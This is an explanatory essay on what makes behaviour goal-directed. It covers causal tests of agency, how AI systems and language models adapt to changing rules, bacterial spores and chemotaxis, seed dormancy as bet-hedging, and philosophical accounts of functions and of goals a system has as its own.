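In the first row, nobody could tell an adapting mouse from a static one that always goes right, because both make the same move and get the cheese 70% of the time. When the cheese odds reverse, the adapting mouse switches to the left and still gets the cheese 70% of the time, while the static mouse drops to 30%. A mouse that flips a coin gets the cheese half the time in every row and never changes its strategy. In the third row, the cheese is mostly on the right, as in the first, but the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, so a mouse that wants the cheese should aim left.

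The experimenter has to make a change that alters which move is better. If the chance of cheese on the right falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, trying to go right still succeeds 55% of the time, against 45% for left, so an adapting mouse has no reason to switch. If *p* is the chance that the mouse goes where it intends and *q* is the chance that the cheese is on the right, the probability of success is higher for right than for left by (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). The better move therefore changes only when *p* or *q* crosses ½. If *p* is exactly ½, both moves are always equally good, and the experimenter learns nothing about the mouse by moving the cheese.

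### Ordinary variables and mechanism variables

Kenton and colleagues make the test precise by using two kinds of variable. Ordinary or "object-level" variables take a value in each trial. Here, these are the mouse's move, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on the ordinary variables that influence it. The mouse's strategy is the mechanism for its move, the slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism for its position, and the cheese odds are the mechanism for whether it gets the cheese.

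The experimenter tests whether one variable influences another by holding everything else fixed, changing the first and watching the second. If changing the cheese odds changes the mouse's strategy, there is a link from the first mechanism to the second. The static and random mice have no such link.

A mouse that adapts will respond to both the ice and the cheese odds, so a link between its strategy and either one doesn't by itself show what the mouse is after. If the experimenter hands out cheese by coin toss, wherever the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants cheese stops adjusting to the ice. This shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. In another experiment, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it does. Its moves then no longer affect whether it gets cheese, so if its strategy still changes with the cheese odds, it isn't changing for the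 sake of the cheese.

Psychologists ran similar experiments on animals long before. According to *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, an action classically counts as goal-directed if it depends on both the current value of the goal and the causal link between action and outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the standard tests. In one, an animal learns to press a lever for food, then presses less once the food starts to arrive whether or not it presses. In the other, the animal learns two actions that produce different foods, then eats its fill of one food before choosing between the actions. In the rat study, the animals received no food during this choice, so they couldn't learn from the test which action was rewarded.

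One experiment with chicks closely resembles the third row of the table. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* recounts how the psychologist Hershberger built a "looking glass world" in which a food bowl moved away from hungry chicks twice as fast as they ran toward it, and came closer twice as fast as they ran away. To eat, a chick had to overcome its tendency to run toward food. Running toward food looks goal-directed in an ordinary farmyard, but a chick that never learned to run away from the bowl in this experiment would be following a fixed rule.

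### What must the system be told?

A mouse can't adapt to a change it can't detect. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese once, even a perfectly rational mouse will go right as usual. Kenton and colleagues therefore count only changes that the system can learn about before it settles on a strategy. The experimenter can explain the change to a person, but with a mouse has to keep the new odds in place over many trials until its behaviour stops changing. Strictly speaking, this would take infinitely many trials.

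A mouse's failure to adapt is hard to interpret. The mouse may have no goal, but it may also have failed to notice the change, learn slowly, or want something other than cheese. A mouse that does adapt provides much better evidence, especially if it also passes the experiments that separate ends from means.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but the proof assumes agents that always respond as well as possible to whatever the experimenter arranges and never switch between equally good strategies without a reason. Real animals don't reliably do either. The procedure also fails when two agents share a goal. If a person and a robot both serve the person's preferences, it detects only one agent.

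### Thermostats and the people who design them

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder, so the heater stays on. If a controller normally halves the gap between the actual and target temperatures at each step, reversing its corrections makes a gap of 4 degrees grow to 6 and then 9. The thermostat responds to changes in temperature but not to a change in how its actions affect the temperature, so by this definition it isn't an agent.

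But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat to turn it on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and its creation process together are an agent. They see this as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

The argument does explain why a thermostat seems more purposeful than a rock. Its rule suits the heater because somebody fitted one to the other. But the same reasoning applies to a cork. If bottles had wider necks, manufacturers would cut wider corks, so a cork together with its manufacturer also passes the test. People do all of the adapting, and most of us would say that the cork has a purpose but wouldn't call it even part of an agent. In the comments on *discovering agents*, an online summary of the paper, Roman Leventov raises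 the related worry that most readers think of an agent as a physical system, and "a thermostat with its creation process" is an odd sort of object.

### Can a frozen AI system adapt?

In 2022, Kenton and colleagues reached the same conclusion about most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts, since retraining in a changed world would usually produce a different policy. The finished policy generally doesn't adapt, because its developers freeze it after training. A program that learned to go left because the cheese was always on the left will keep going left after the cheese moves.

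Freezing a system doesn't necessarily stop it from adapting, though. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys systems that adapt while all their parameters stay fixed. Along with the current observation, such a system receives a record of its recent actions and their results, called its context. As the record grows, the system may respond differently to the same observation.

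A frozen system can qualify if the experimenter treats earlier trials as shaping its strategy and the current trial as what the strategy responds to. The test requires the same division for a mouse. If a strategy instead covers every possible history, the frozen system's strategy never changes, because it always gives the same response to the same history. But a mouse's whole life, including everything it would learn, could also be described as a single fixed rule from histories to moves.

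*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tested how well a frozen model adapts its predictions of what actions will do in simulated worlds. In one test, the same force moved an object by an amount unlike any in training. The model picked the correct resulting image 11.7% of the time with no examples and 32.9% of the time with 256 examples. It also reached its goals more often with the examples. In another test, a gate was supposed to block sideways movement, but the model often predicted movement straight through it.

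Language models can sometimes change their responses very quickly. In a task where the correct responses reversed without warning, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) found that both people and language models followed the old rule until their first mistake. That one error was enough for them to reverse their other responses too, without relearning each one.

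Language models adapt less well on harder tasks. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models simulated decisions governed by hidden rules. Partway through, without notice, the test swapped one factor in the rule for another and reversed the effect of a third. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, the six models that had been doing better than chance lost an average of 26.9 points. They recovered only partly, ending 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. They noticed the swap but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and noticed the reversal but missed the swap in only 4.1%. The icy floor in the third row of the table undergoes the same kind of reversal.

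A short instruction can greatly improve how consistently a model sticks with what works. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave models several groups of tools that did the same job, then silently changed which group worked. Ye scored each model from 0 to 1 on how consistently it kept to the working group after each change. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.14, mostly because it kept calling other groups alongside the working one. When Ye told it to reuse whatever had just worked and to switch after a failure, it scored 0.86. The same instruction raised MiMo-V2.5's score only from 0.13 to 0.15.

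These results fit a scale better than a yes or no. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues that shares several authors with the 2022 paper, treats adaptation as a matter of degree. A system may adapt quickly or slowly, and to many kinds of change or only a few. The post uses Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others, and puts language models in the last group because people can teach them things in a prompt. It also lists reinforcement-learning policies among agents, without the earlier condition about the training process.

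### Who chooses the variables?

The test's result also depends on what the experimenter includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that someone can build one that gives correct readings.

| Variables in the model | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
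| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer is a decision in one model, a goal in another and neither in the first. None of these descriptions is wrong, because someone decided to make that thermometer and the designer wanted the blueprint to produce it. But an observer can't work out these labels by examining the thermometer alone. MacDermott and colleagues describe a Mr Jones, whose only choice in their model is whether to turn on his lawn sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to that model, though he can still walk around his garden.

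Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of agents, raised a more basic problem in the comments on *Discovering Agents*. The test is easy to apply once someone has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but physical systems don't come already divided. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and suspected that such questions have no objectively right answer.

Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that the method relies on this division, but pointed out that repetition can provide it. The paper's example is a gambler's problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several levers and receives a reward. The program's strategy in the second round depends on which lever it picked in the first and what reward it received. If the model leaves out the details of the first round, the strategy depends directly on how the levers give rewards. The ordinary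 variables are whatever happens within a round, and the mechanisms are whatever stays the same from round to round. This works well for levers and mice in mazes but, as Leventov observed, is less helpful for a person who changes plans mid-round because of a single event.

### Does a bacterium qualify without its evolution?

Everitt replied that people would have evolved different reflexes under different conditions, so he saw a spinal reflex as "an agentic decision by evolution". He saw an ant's decision to fight the same way. He suggested reserving "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without evolving again, as humans can.

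*The cognitive cell* explains that when a mammal swallows the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium first warms to about 37 degrees in the mouth and then loses nearly all its oxygen in the gut. Warming is therefore a sign that oxygen is about to run out, and researchers have tested whether the bacteria use such signs to prepare. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* attributes this kind of anticipation to millions of years of passing through intestines. Because the bacteria have no neurons, they would have acquired it mainly through changes to their genes or to how those genes are regulated.

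If warming started to signal plenty of oxygen instead, a bacterium with a purely inherited response would keep preparing for the wrong conditions, much as the thermostat keeps running the rewired heater. Its descendants could change over many generations, as bacteria that prepared correctly left more offspring. The lineage would also pass the test of carrying the mouse to a random square, because selection would stop matching the response to the oxygen if preparing no longer affected survival. So under the 2022 definition, this response counts as agency only if we consider the bacterium together with its evolution.

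Other responses might adapt without evolution. *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure* (Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov, 2021) models a common form of chemical control in cells, in which the end product of a process slows its own production. With a simple extension, the modelled cell could learn the pattern of changes in its surroundings within its lifetime and act on what it had learned. This is a mathematical model, so it shows only that a cell without neurons could adapt this way. MacDermott and colleagues count bacteria as agents either way, because they see agency as a matter of degree and adapting over evolutionary time as a slow form of adaptation.

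## Do living things also use static and random strategies?

Living things supply the standard examples of goal-directed behaviour, but much of what they do looks static or random. Bacterial spores can lie unchanged for years, swimming bacteria turn in directions unrelated to where the food is, and desert plants leave some of their seeds dormant in years when all could have grown. Some of this behaviour is part of a larger strategy that responds to the world, and the rest helps organisms when they have nothing useful to respond to.

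### Dormant spores

When nutrients run out, some bacteria turn into spores, which are partly dried cells inside a protective coat. *Dry versus wet dormancy* describes the core of a *Bacillus subtilis* spore as glass-like, with so little water that chemical reactions nearly stop, although the machinery for restarting growth stays intact. The spore seems to follow a static strategy of doing nothing, but it can't be completely static, or it would never germinate (return to active life) when nutrients came back.

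*Electrochemical potential enables dormant spores to integrate environmental signals* (Kikuchi, Galera-Laporta et al., 2022) reports a test of whether spores register nutrients while they stay dormant. The researchers gave 2,244 spores a three-minute pulse of L-alanine, a nutrient that triggers germination. About 95% stayed dormant, and spores that did not respond to a pulse showed no sign of waking over the next 20 hours. But when a second, identical pulse followed two hours later, about half of the remaining spores germinated.

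If the first pulse had not changed the spores that stayed dormant, the second should have woken about 5% of them, or fewer, since the most sensitive spores had already woken. It woke more than that, so the first pulse must have changed them. An observer who gave only one pulse would have called nearly all the spores static. Over several pulses, they follow a reactive rule with a memory, because their response to a pulse depends on whether there was an earlier one.

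Kikuchi and colleagues compare the spore to a neuron that adds up small inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. In their model, the spore starts with a store of potassium. Nutrients open channels in its membrane, letting some potassium leak out, and the channels close when the nutrients are gone. The spore germinates once its potassium falls below a certain level. The leak needs no energy because the potassium flows down a concentration gradient that the cell set up while forming the spore.

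They tested the model by interfering with potassium. Mutant spores that lacked a potassium importer, and so started with less potassium, were much quicker to respond, and 42% germinated after one pulse. Mutants without a potassium channel also started with less, and 30% germinated after one pulse, but later pulses raised their chances of germinating far less than usual. In normal spores, a very high concentration of potassium outside almost abolished the effect of the first pulse on the response to the second. The same concentration of sorbitol, a sugar alcohol, made no difference, so the strength of the solution alone wasn't the cause.

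Other researchers accept the memory but dispute the explanation. Kikuchi and colleagues had used a dye, thioflavin-T, to track electrical changes in the spores. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Thioflavin-T does not report on electrochemical potential and memory*, found that spores stripped of their protein coat still remembered a pulse, although the dye showed no early change in them. They also note that the memory fades with time and in warmer conditions, which the potassium model doesn't easily explain. de Koster, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A mathematical kinetic model of memory in Bacillus subtilis spore germination*, reproduce the memory without any electrical store. In their model, it is held in the receptors that detect nutrients and in a channel protein with three states, though they haven't shown experimentally that the three states exist. The results with mutants and added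 potassium don't rely on the dye, so potassium probably plays some role, but where a spore keeps its memory is unsettled.

Whether a spore stays inactive also depends on its surroundings. *Enantiomer sensing enables social avoidance by bacterial spores* tested *B. subtilis* spores on fluids in which 24 other species of bacteria had grown, and only 3 of the fluids made more than a tenth of the spores germinate. According to *A Waking Review*, these spores also germinate at random, but much less often in poor surroundings.

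### Runs and tumbles

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several thin filaments. When they turn one way, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a "run". When they turn the other way, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" briefly on the spot before setting off in a new direction. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown first measured this in 1972 with a microscope that followed single cells in three dimensions. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* repeated the measurement on the same strain with far more cells. In *Characterization and Control of the Run-and-Tumble Dynamics of Escherichia Coli*, Kurzthaler, Zhao and colleagues (2022) worked out how long runs and tumbles last from the movement of whole populations.

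| Measurement | Cells | Average run | Average tumble | Share of time spent running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Brown | 35 | 0.86 s | 0.14 s | 86% |
| *High-throughput 3D tracking* | 2,551 | 0.64 s | 0.19 s | 77% |
| Kurzthaler and colleagues | at least 10,000 | 2.39 s | 0.38 s | 86% |

The times vary with the strain, the liquid and the method, but the pattern is the same. In uniform surroundings, a run has a constant chance of ending at each instant, however long it has lasted. If τ is the average run time, the probability that a run lasts longer than *t* is e^(−t/τ). With Berg and Brown's average of 0.86 seconds, about one run in ten lasts more than two seconds. The direction after a tumble is also largely random, though small turns are somewhat more common than large ones.

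This fits the definition of a random strategy, and it is useful even when there is no food to find. We can calculate from Kurzthaler and colleagues' measurements that a cell typically ends up about 260 micrometres from its starting point after a minute, which is about 260 times its own width. A cell that didn't swim, and was only jostled by water molecules, would get about 9 micrometres away.

In a gradient, where an attractive chemical is more concentrated in one direction, the walk becomes biased. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calls *E. coli* an "optimist" because runs that happen to lead up the gradient last longer, while runs down it are no shorter than usual. The cell still doesn't choose its direction. If it swims at 20 micrometres per second and alternates between 1.5 seconds up the gradient and 1 second down, it gains 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds.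 Most real runs are partly sideways, so progress is slower. In Berg's simulations, cells drifted up the gradient at about 8% of their swimming speed.

The cell finds the right direction by comparing the average concentration over the last second with the average over the three seconds before. Comparing its front with its back wouldn't work, because a moving cell always absorbs more molecules in front, so every direction would seem to be an improvement. As a simplified example, if the concentration rises by one unit per second, the average over the last second is two units higher than the earlier average, and the cell becomes less likely to tumble. If the concentration is constant, the two averages are equal and its likelihood of tumbling doesn't change.

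Berg and Brown showed this by using an enzyme to produce an attractant evenly throughout the liquid. Runs became longer in every direction because the concentration was rising everywhere. The cells behaved as if they were making progress, although their movements had no effect on what they encountered.

So a bacterium in a gradient combines random and goal-directed behavior. The direction it takes after a tumble doesn't depend on where the food is, but the timing of its tumbles does. An observer would need to watch for a while to notice this. *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria*, a study of the related bacterium *Salmonella*, reports that in earlier work on many cells, runs toward an attractant were about 1.5 times as long as runs away from it, but that some of the 23 cells tracked individually in the study showed no difference.

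Some mutant bacteria swim well but don't respond to any attractant, according to a 1969 article by the biochemist Julius Adler, reproduced in Lecuit's lecture *Cellular Motility*. Their strategy doesn't depend on the chemicals around them, so they can't direct their movement toward food as normal bacteria do.

### When is it better to be unpredictable?

Bacteria use chance because they can't detect which way to go. Chance can also help when an opponent may be trying to guess what you will do. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ.

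If the player who wants the coins to differ always shows heads, an opponent who notices this can win every time by showing heads too. If the player shows heads with probability *p*, an opponent who knows *p* can win with probability equal to the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.7, the opponent can win 70% of the time. At *p* = 0.5, the opponent wins half the time, whatever the opponent does.

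The player's choice has to be unpredictable, as well as showing each side equally often. A player who alternates between heads and tails shows heads half the time, but an opponent who spots the pattern will win every round. The same reasoning would apply to a hare that can dodge left or right when a dog is about to catch it. Its goal is to escape, and a fixed preference for one side would help the dog.

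The drawback of randomising is that a player who does it can't take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. If the opponent always shows heads, always showing tails would win every round, but a player who flips a coin still wins only half of them.

### Seeds that wait

A desert plant faces something closer to the "nature" of game theory, which has no interest in the outcome. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely and a seed can't detect which is coming. A seed that sprouts produces four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. One that stays dormant survives until the next year.

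If all the seeds in a line sprout every year, the first bad year kills the line, and its chance of lasting ten years is 1 in 1,024. Yet a sprouting seed leaves two seeds on average, while a dormant seed leaves only one. The average for sprouting is high only because a line that gets ten good years in a row has more than a million descendants for each original seed.

Now let each seed sprout with probability *f*. In a large population, the number of seeds is multiplied by 1 + 3*f* in a good year and by 1 − *f* in a bad one. Over many years the two kinds of year come up about equally often, so the typical yearly growth factor is the square root of their product:

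√((1 + 3*f*)(1 − *f*)).

This is largest when *f* is one third, where it equals √(4/3), or about 1.15.

| Share of seeds that sprout | Good year | Bad year | Average of the two | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 1 | × 1 | 1 | 0% |
| One third | × 2 | × ⅔ | 1.33 | 15% |
| Half | × 2.5 | × ½ | 1.5 | 12% |
| Two thirds | × 3 | × ⅓ | 1.67 | 0% |
| All | × 4 | × 0 | 2 | Extinct after the first bad year |

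The ecologist Dan Cohen published the general form of this model in 1966. According to *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, a sprouting seed in the model leaves *Y* seeds in a good year, and a dormant seed survives the year with probability *V*. The example above has *Y* = 4 and *V* = 1. If one dormant seed in ten died each year, the best share to sprout would rise to about 35%, and long-run growth would fall to about 8%.

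The best share also depends on the climate. In the example with *V* = 1, it is (4*q* − 1)/3, where *q* is the probability of a good year. This gives two thirds when three years in four are good, and zero when only one in four is.

Biologists call it bet-hedging when an organism accepts a lower average return in exchange for less variation. According to *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, delayed germination is the classic example, and field research has clearly demonstrated it in Sonoran Desert annuals. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* says that desert annuals keep some seeds dormant even when conditions are favourable, and compares this to an investor spreading money over several assets.

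The 15% figure applies to large populations. A line with only one seed has a 1 in 6 chance of dying out in its first year, which happens if the seed sprouts and the year is bad. With ten seeds, the chance that all of them sprout in a bad year is less than 1 in 100,000. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* argues more generally that a line's chance of survival depends on both its typical growth rate and how much its growth varies.

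Mixing helps the seeds, although it hurt the mouse. When the cheese was usually on the left, any random mix of left and right did worse than always going left. But a year's weather affects all the seeds at once, and the results multiply from year to year, so one year with no survivors ends the plant's line, however well it did before. The mix doesn't strictly have to be random. A plant could do just as well by making exactly one quick-sprouting seed in every three, and what looks random in a single seed would then be the result of the parent's fixed rule. In matching pennies, by contrast, the player gains nothing from a fixed schedule that the opponent can learn.

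A seed that could foresee the weather would do better than one using a static or random strategy. It would sprout only in good years, and its descendants would double in number every year on average instead of growing by 15%.

### Getting out of a dead end

A random strategy can also help when a goal-directed one gets stuck. In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026), a simulated forager each day has to cross a grid with barriers to get from its home to food. It can see only the neighbouring squares. A purely random forager wastes a huge number of moves. A purely greedy one, which always takes a step that brings it closer to the food, may walk into a dead end where every such step is blocked.

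Madani and colleagues combine the greedy and random strategies. Their forager moves greedily until no greedy move is possible, then moves at random for a while before trying the greedy strategy again. Each time it gets stuck on the same day, it doubles the time it spends moving at random. A forager that took only one random step out of a deep dead end would usually go straight back in, but longer and longer random walks eventually take it far enough away to find another route. The combination does better than either strategy alone.

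Here too, the random moves only substitute for knowledge. Foragers that remembered where they had met barriers, made a map and planned a route did better than the mixture, and in the larger and more cluttered grids some reached the food in less than a twentieth of the steps. Their advantage held as long as the barriers didn't move too often from day to day and the forager knew fairly well where it was. When they didn't know where the food was, even these foragers did best with a separate strategy for exploring.

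### Van Hateren's criterion for life

All of these organisms use chance, but so do non-living things such as roulette wheels. In 2013 J. H. van Hateren, a researcher at the University of Groningen, proposed that living things differ from everything else in how they use it. In his view, life consists of material systems capable of "active causation", in which an organism uses an estimate of its own fitness (its expected rate of reproduction) to set how variable its changes are.

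van Hateren (2015), in *The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena*, describes a feedback loop with four steps:

1. Processes inside the organism produce a rough estimate of its fitness. A bacterium that senses a lack of nutrients, for example, may lower its estimate. No single molecule has to represent the result, and the organism doesn't have to be aware of it.
2. The estimate controls the size of random changes in the organism. A low estimate leads to large changes and a high estimate to small ones.
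3. The changes alter how well the organism does, for better or worse.
4. The estimate then rises or falls, and the loop starts again.

An organism that changes its behavior in random directions will still tend to stay with whatever works if it changes a lot when it is doing badly and little when it is doing well. Suppose an animal wanders between a rich patch and a poor one without choosing either, and each hour has a 10% chance of leaving the rich patch and a 50% chance of leaving the poor one. It will spend 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, of its time in the rich patch.

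Natural selection is supposed to keep the estimate close to the organism's real fitness, because organisms with badly wrong estimates would change at the wrong times. In van Hateren's view, this makes an organism's goals real, rather than just a useful way for observers to describe it.

The best evidence concerns heredity. Many cells raise their mutation rate when exposed to toxins or harmful temperatures. Most of the extra mutations do harm, but one may help some of the offspring survive. Cells do this through various mechanisms that seem to have evolved several times, which is some evidence against the simpler explanation that stress just damages DNA faster than cells can repair it. The rise in mutations alone wouldn't rule that explanation out. Van Hateren also reports simulations in which populations that adjusted their variability this way outcompeted populations with fixed variability.

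The evidence from behaviour is weaker. Van Hateren offered the tumbling of *E. coli* as a possible example, on the grounds that the cell changes direction more often when it senses little attractant. Berg's account fits this only in part. What mainly matters is whether the concentration has changed in the last few seconds, so a cell in a steady but poor environment may tumble no more than one in a steady and rich environment. A moderate decline doesn't make it tumble more either. Good news reduces the variability, as the theory requires, but bad news doesn't increase it. (The level isn't always irrelevant, since Berg and Brown did find longer runs after they added the amino acid serine evenly to the liquid.)

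It is also doubtful that the signal is an estimate of fitness. Adler found that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose were still strongly drawn to it, and that normal *E. coli* ignored glycerol, which it can live on. Van Hateren can answer that the estimate only has to be roughly right, and that galactose is usually food in a normal bacterium's surroundings. This is a fair answer, but it makes the criterion easy to satisfy, because almost any sensor that natural selection has preserved will have some connection to reproduction.

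Dormant spores raise a similar problem. They germinate at random, but less often in poor surroundings, whereas the theory predicts more random change when things go badly. One could count a dormant spore as doing well, because germinating without nutrients would kill it, but the theory predicts nothing if an observer can redefine "doing well" to suit whatever the organism does. Van Hateren proposed a test that could avoid this. A researcher would find the part of an organism's behaviour that no predictable process explains, then check whether it varies more when estimated fitness is low. But the estimate is spread throughout the organism's physiology, so the researcher would need a way to measure it apart from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

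Non-living things can also show variability that depends on conditions. Sand scattered on a vibrating metal plate collects along the lines where the plate hardly moves, because the grains keep jumping everywhere else. Madani and colleagues' forager moves at random for longer each time its greedy strategy fails. Van Hateren accepts that non-living systems can show such controlled randomness, but expects it to be short-lived unless evolution stabilises it. Sand grains and the forager don't count as alive because neither has a fitness that it estimates. The criterion therefore relies heavily on reproduction and natural selection, which many definitions of life already include.

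It also classifies some cases in unexpected ways. A mule counts as living because its behaviour can involve active causation, even though it rarely reproduces. Spores count because they will be capable of active causation later. Flames and growing crystals don't count, as most people would want. But a chemical system that copied itself and evolved with a fixed mutation rate wouldn't count either, unless it varied its behaviour in the required way, and a system that maintained itself by purely deterministic means wouldn't count at all. Van Hateren acknowledged that nobody knows whether active causation in behaviour occurs in all forms of life, but assumed that it does.

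According to van Hateren, an inherited or learned response that runs automatically doesn't directly involve agency, although agency may have helped to produce it. Counterintuitively, this means that a mouse that has learned where the cheese is, and goes there every time, is exercising less agency than it did while it was still searching by trial and error. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the trained mouse the higher score, because its moves are more predictable from the goal.

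## What would make a goal the system's own?

A heat-seeking missile and a bacterium both correct their course. The missile turns when its target drifts from the centre of its sensor's view, and the bacterium delays its next tumble while the concentration of food around it rises. But many people would say only the bacterium has a goal of its own, and the missile's goal belongs to whoever built or fired it.

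A system's movements alone don't show that a goal is its own. Some writers say that a bacterium's goal of reaching food is its own because swimming toward food helped its ancestors reproduce. Others say it is because of what the bacterium is doing now, which is keeping itself in existence. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (Shirt-Ediss, 2016) describes a similar split in research on the origin of life. Most researchers look for life across generations, in reproduction and evolution, while a smaller group looks for it in how a single cell keeps itself running.

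### What a trait is for

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave the historical idea its best-known form. He proposed that X has the function of doing Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the heart's function. The thumping sound a heart makes is a side effect, even though doctors find it useful.

Christopher Boorse, another philosopher, soon found a case that the formula gets wrong. A scientist notices gas leaking from a broken hose but passes out from the gas before mending the hose. The leak is still there because it knocked the scientist out, yet few people would say that knocking the scientist out is its function. Many later writers therefore require a function to have a history of selection. A trait's selected function is the effect that led natural selection to favour it. Animals whose hearts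 pumped well left more descendants, whereas the leak has no such history.

This account handles some cases that definitions based on behaviour alone get wrong. Nothing selected marbles for returning to the bottom of bowls, so returning there isn't a marble's function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because that is what earlier hearts did, so we can call it faulty.

Mayr drew a related contrast between two kinds of process that arrive at an end. "Teleomatic" processes, such as a stone falling or a piece of iron cooling, reach their end state just by following physical laws. In a "teleonomic" process, a program (information laid down beforehand) guides the process to its end. Desmond's *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* quotes a 1961 passage in which Mayr's examples of programmed behaviour include a bird starting its migration and an insect selecting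 its host plant.

Neither idea separates the bacterium from the missile, though. Wright meant his analysis to cover artefacts too, and a missile's heat sensor is there because it guides missiles to hot targets. Mayr deliberately defined programs broadly and counted the weight inside a loaded die as a very simple one.

A defender of the historical account could restrict it to natural selection. We can trace the missile's goal back to its designers' goals. (If we count the design process as part of the agent, as Kenton and colleagues did for the thermostat, the goal belongs to the missile and its designers together.) Natural selection has no goals, so the bacterium's goal can't come from anyone else's. This argument is reasonable, but it shows only that the goal belongs to nobody else. It doesn't show that the goal is the bacterium's own, since a stag's antlers also have a selected function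 but have no goal.

### The robot lawnmower

Desmond thinks a history of selection counts against a goal being the system's own. Biologists often define an organism's agency as its capacity for goal-directed behaviour, and they also want the word to mean that the organism causes its own behaviour. A robot lawnmower is goal-directed too, but its designers decided in advance how it would respond to whatever it encountered. If natural selection fixed an animal's responses in the same way, Desmond argues, the animal doesn't cause its own behaviour any more than the lawnmower does.

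The argument starts with an animal's behaviour, written as B = f(Γ), where Γ is everything the animal senses and *f* is the rule that links this to what it does. The next question is why the animal has this rule. If natural selection explains it, we can explain the behaviour completely in terms of functions, and calling the animal an agent adds nothing. Desmond compares agency to an expensive new tool, which a contractor should buy only if there is an important job that the old tools can't do.

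One can reply that where a rule came from and whose rule it is are different questions. A woman may love music because her parents played it to her every day, but the love is still hers. The lawnmower seems different mainly because nothing goes well or badly for it when the grass gets long, which has little to do with how it got its rule.

Desmond considers whether novelty could rescue the usual definition. If an animal copes well with something its ancestors never met, natural selection can't have shaped that particular response. A rat that learns to press a lever for food might be an example. But selection may well have shaped the rat's general ability to learn which actions bring food, in which case the rat is still following a selected rule, only a more abstract one.

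Desmond also mentions a proof that certain decision problems with incomplete information are undecidable, and takes this to mean that no list of commands could generate an animal's behaviour in such situations. This doesn't follow, because the proof concerns the search for a best strategy, and an animal could still follow a fixed list of commands that was merely good enough.

In the end Desmond prefers to define agency as deliberation, meaning that the organism itself settles a conflict between goals. Suppose a gazelle is grazing when a lion approaches. Natural selection has given it reasons to eat and reasons to flee, but may not have fixed which should take priority in this case, given how hungry this gazelle is, how fast it can run and whether it has young nearby. On this definition, the action is the gazelle's own if it settles the conflict by weighing these factors rather than at random.

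Bacteria sometimes face conflicts too. *E. coli* has several types of receptor, and some respond to both attractants and repellents. When signals compete, the cell may pause. Receptors also form clusters, where one receptor's state can change the whole cluster's output. How strongly a substance attracts bacteria is only loosely related to how well they grow on it. Desmond leaves open whether this amounts to deliberation, because nobody knows whether natural selection also fixed how a cell resolves such conflicts.

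A researcher would find it hard to tell whether a system is weighing conflicting goals, following an inherited rule with many inputs, or acting by chance. A robotic lawnmower can also face a conflict, between finishing the lawn and recharging its battery, and a programmer can write a rule to settle it. Desmond accepts that observers can distinguish an agent from an automaton only case by case, and thinks the question "is this particular organism an agent?" isn't well formed, because an organism may be an agent in some of its behaviour and not in the rest.

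### Goals that keep a system going

The lawnmower has nothing at stake, and that is where the other account begins. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for being an agent:

- Individuality: the system's own processes mark it off from its surroundings, so no observer has to draw the boundary.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings.
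- Normativity: the system regulates this activity according to a norm that comes from the system itself, so that it can succeed or fail.

An observer can treat a table, a lamp and a computer as one system called "the workplace", but nothing about the objects themselves holds them together as a unit. If every agent needed an observer to mark it out, that observer, also being an agent, would need another, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues test the conditions on five cases.

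| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Norm of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium that swims as its metabolism requires | Yes | Yes | Yes |

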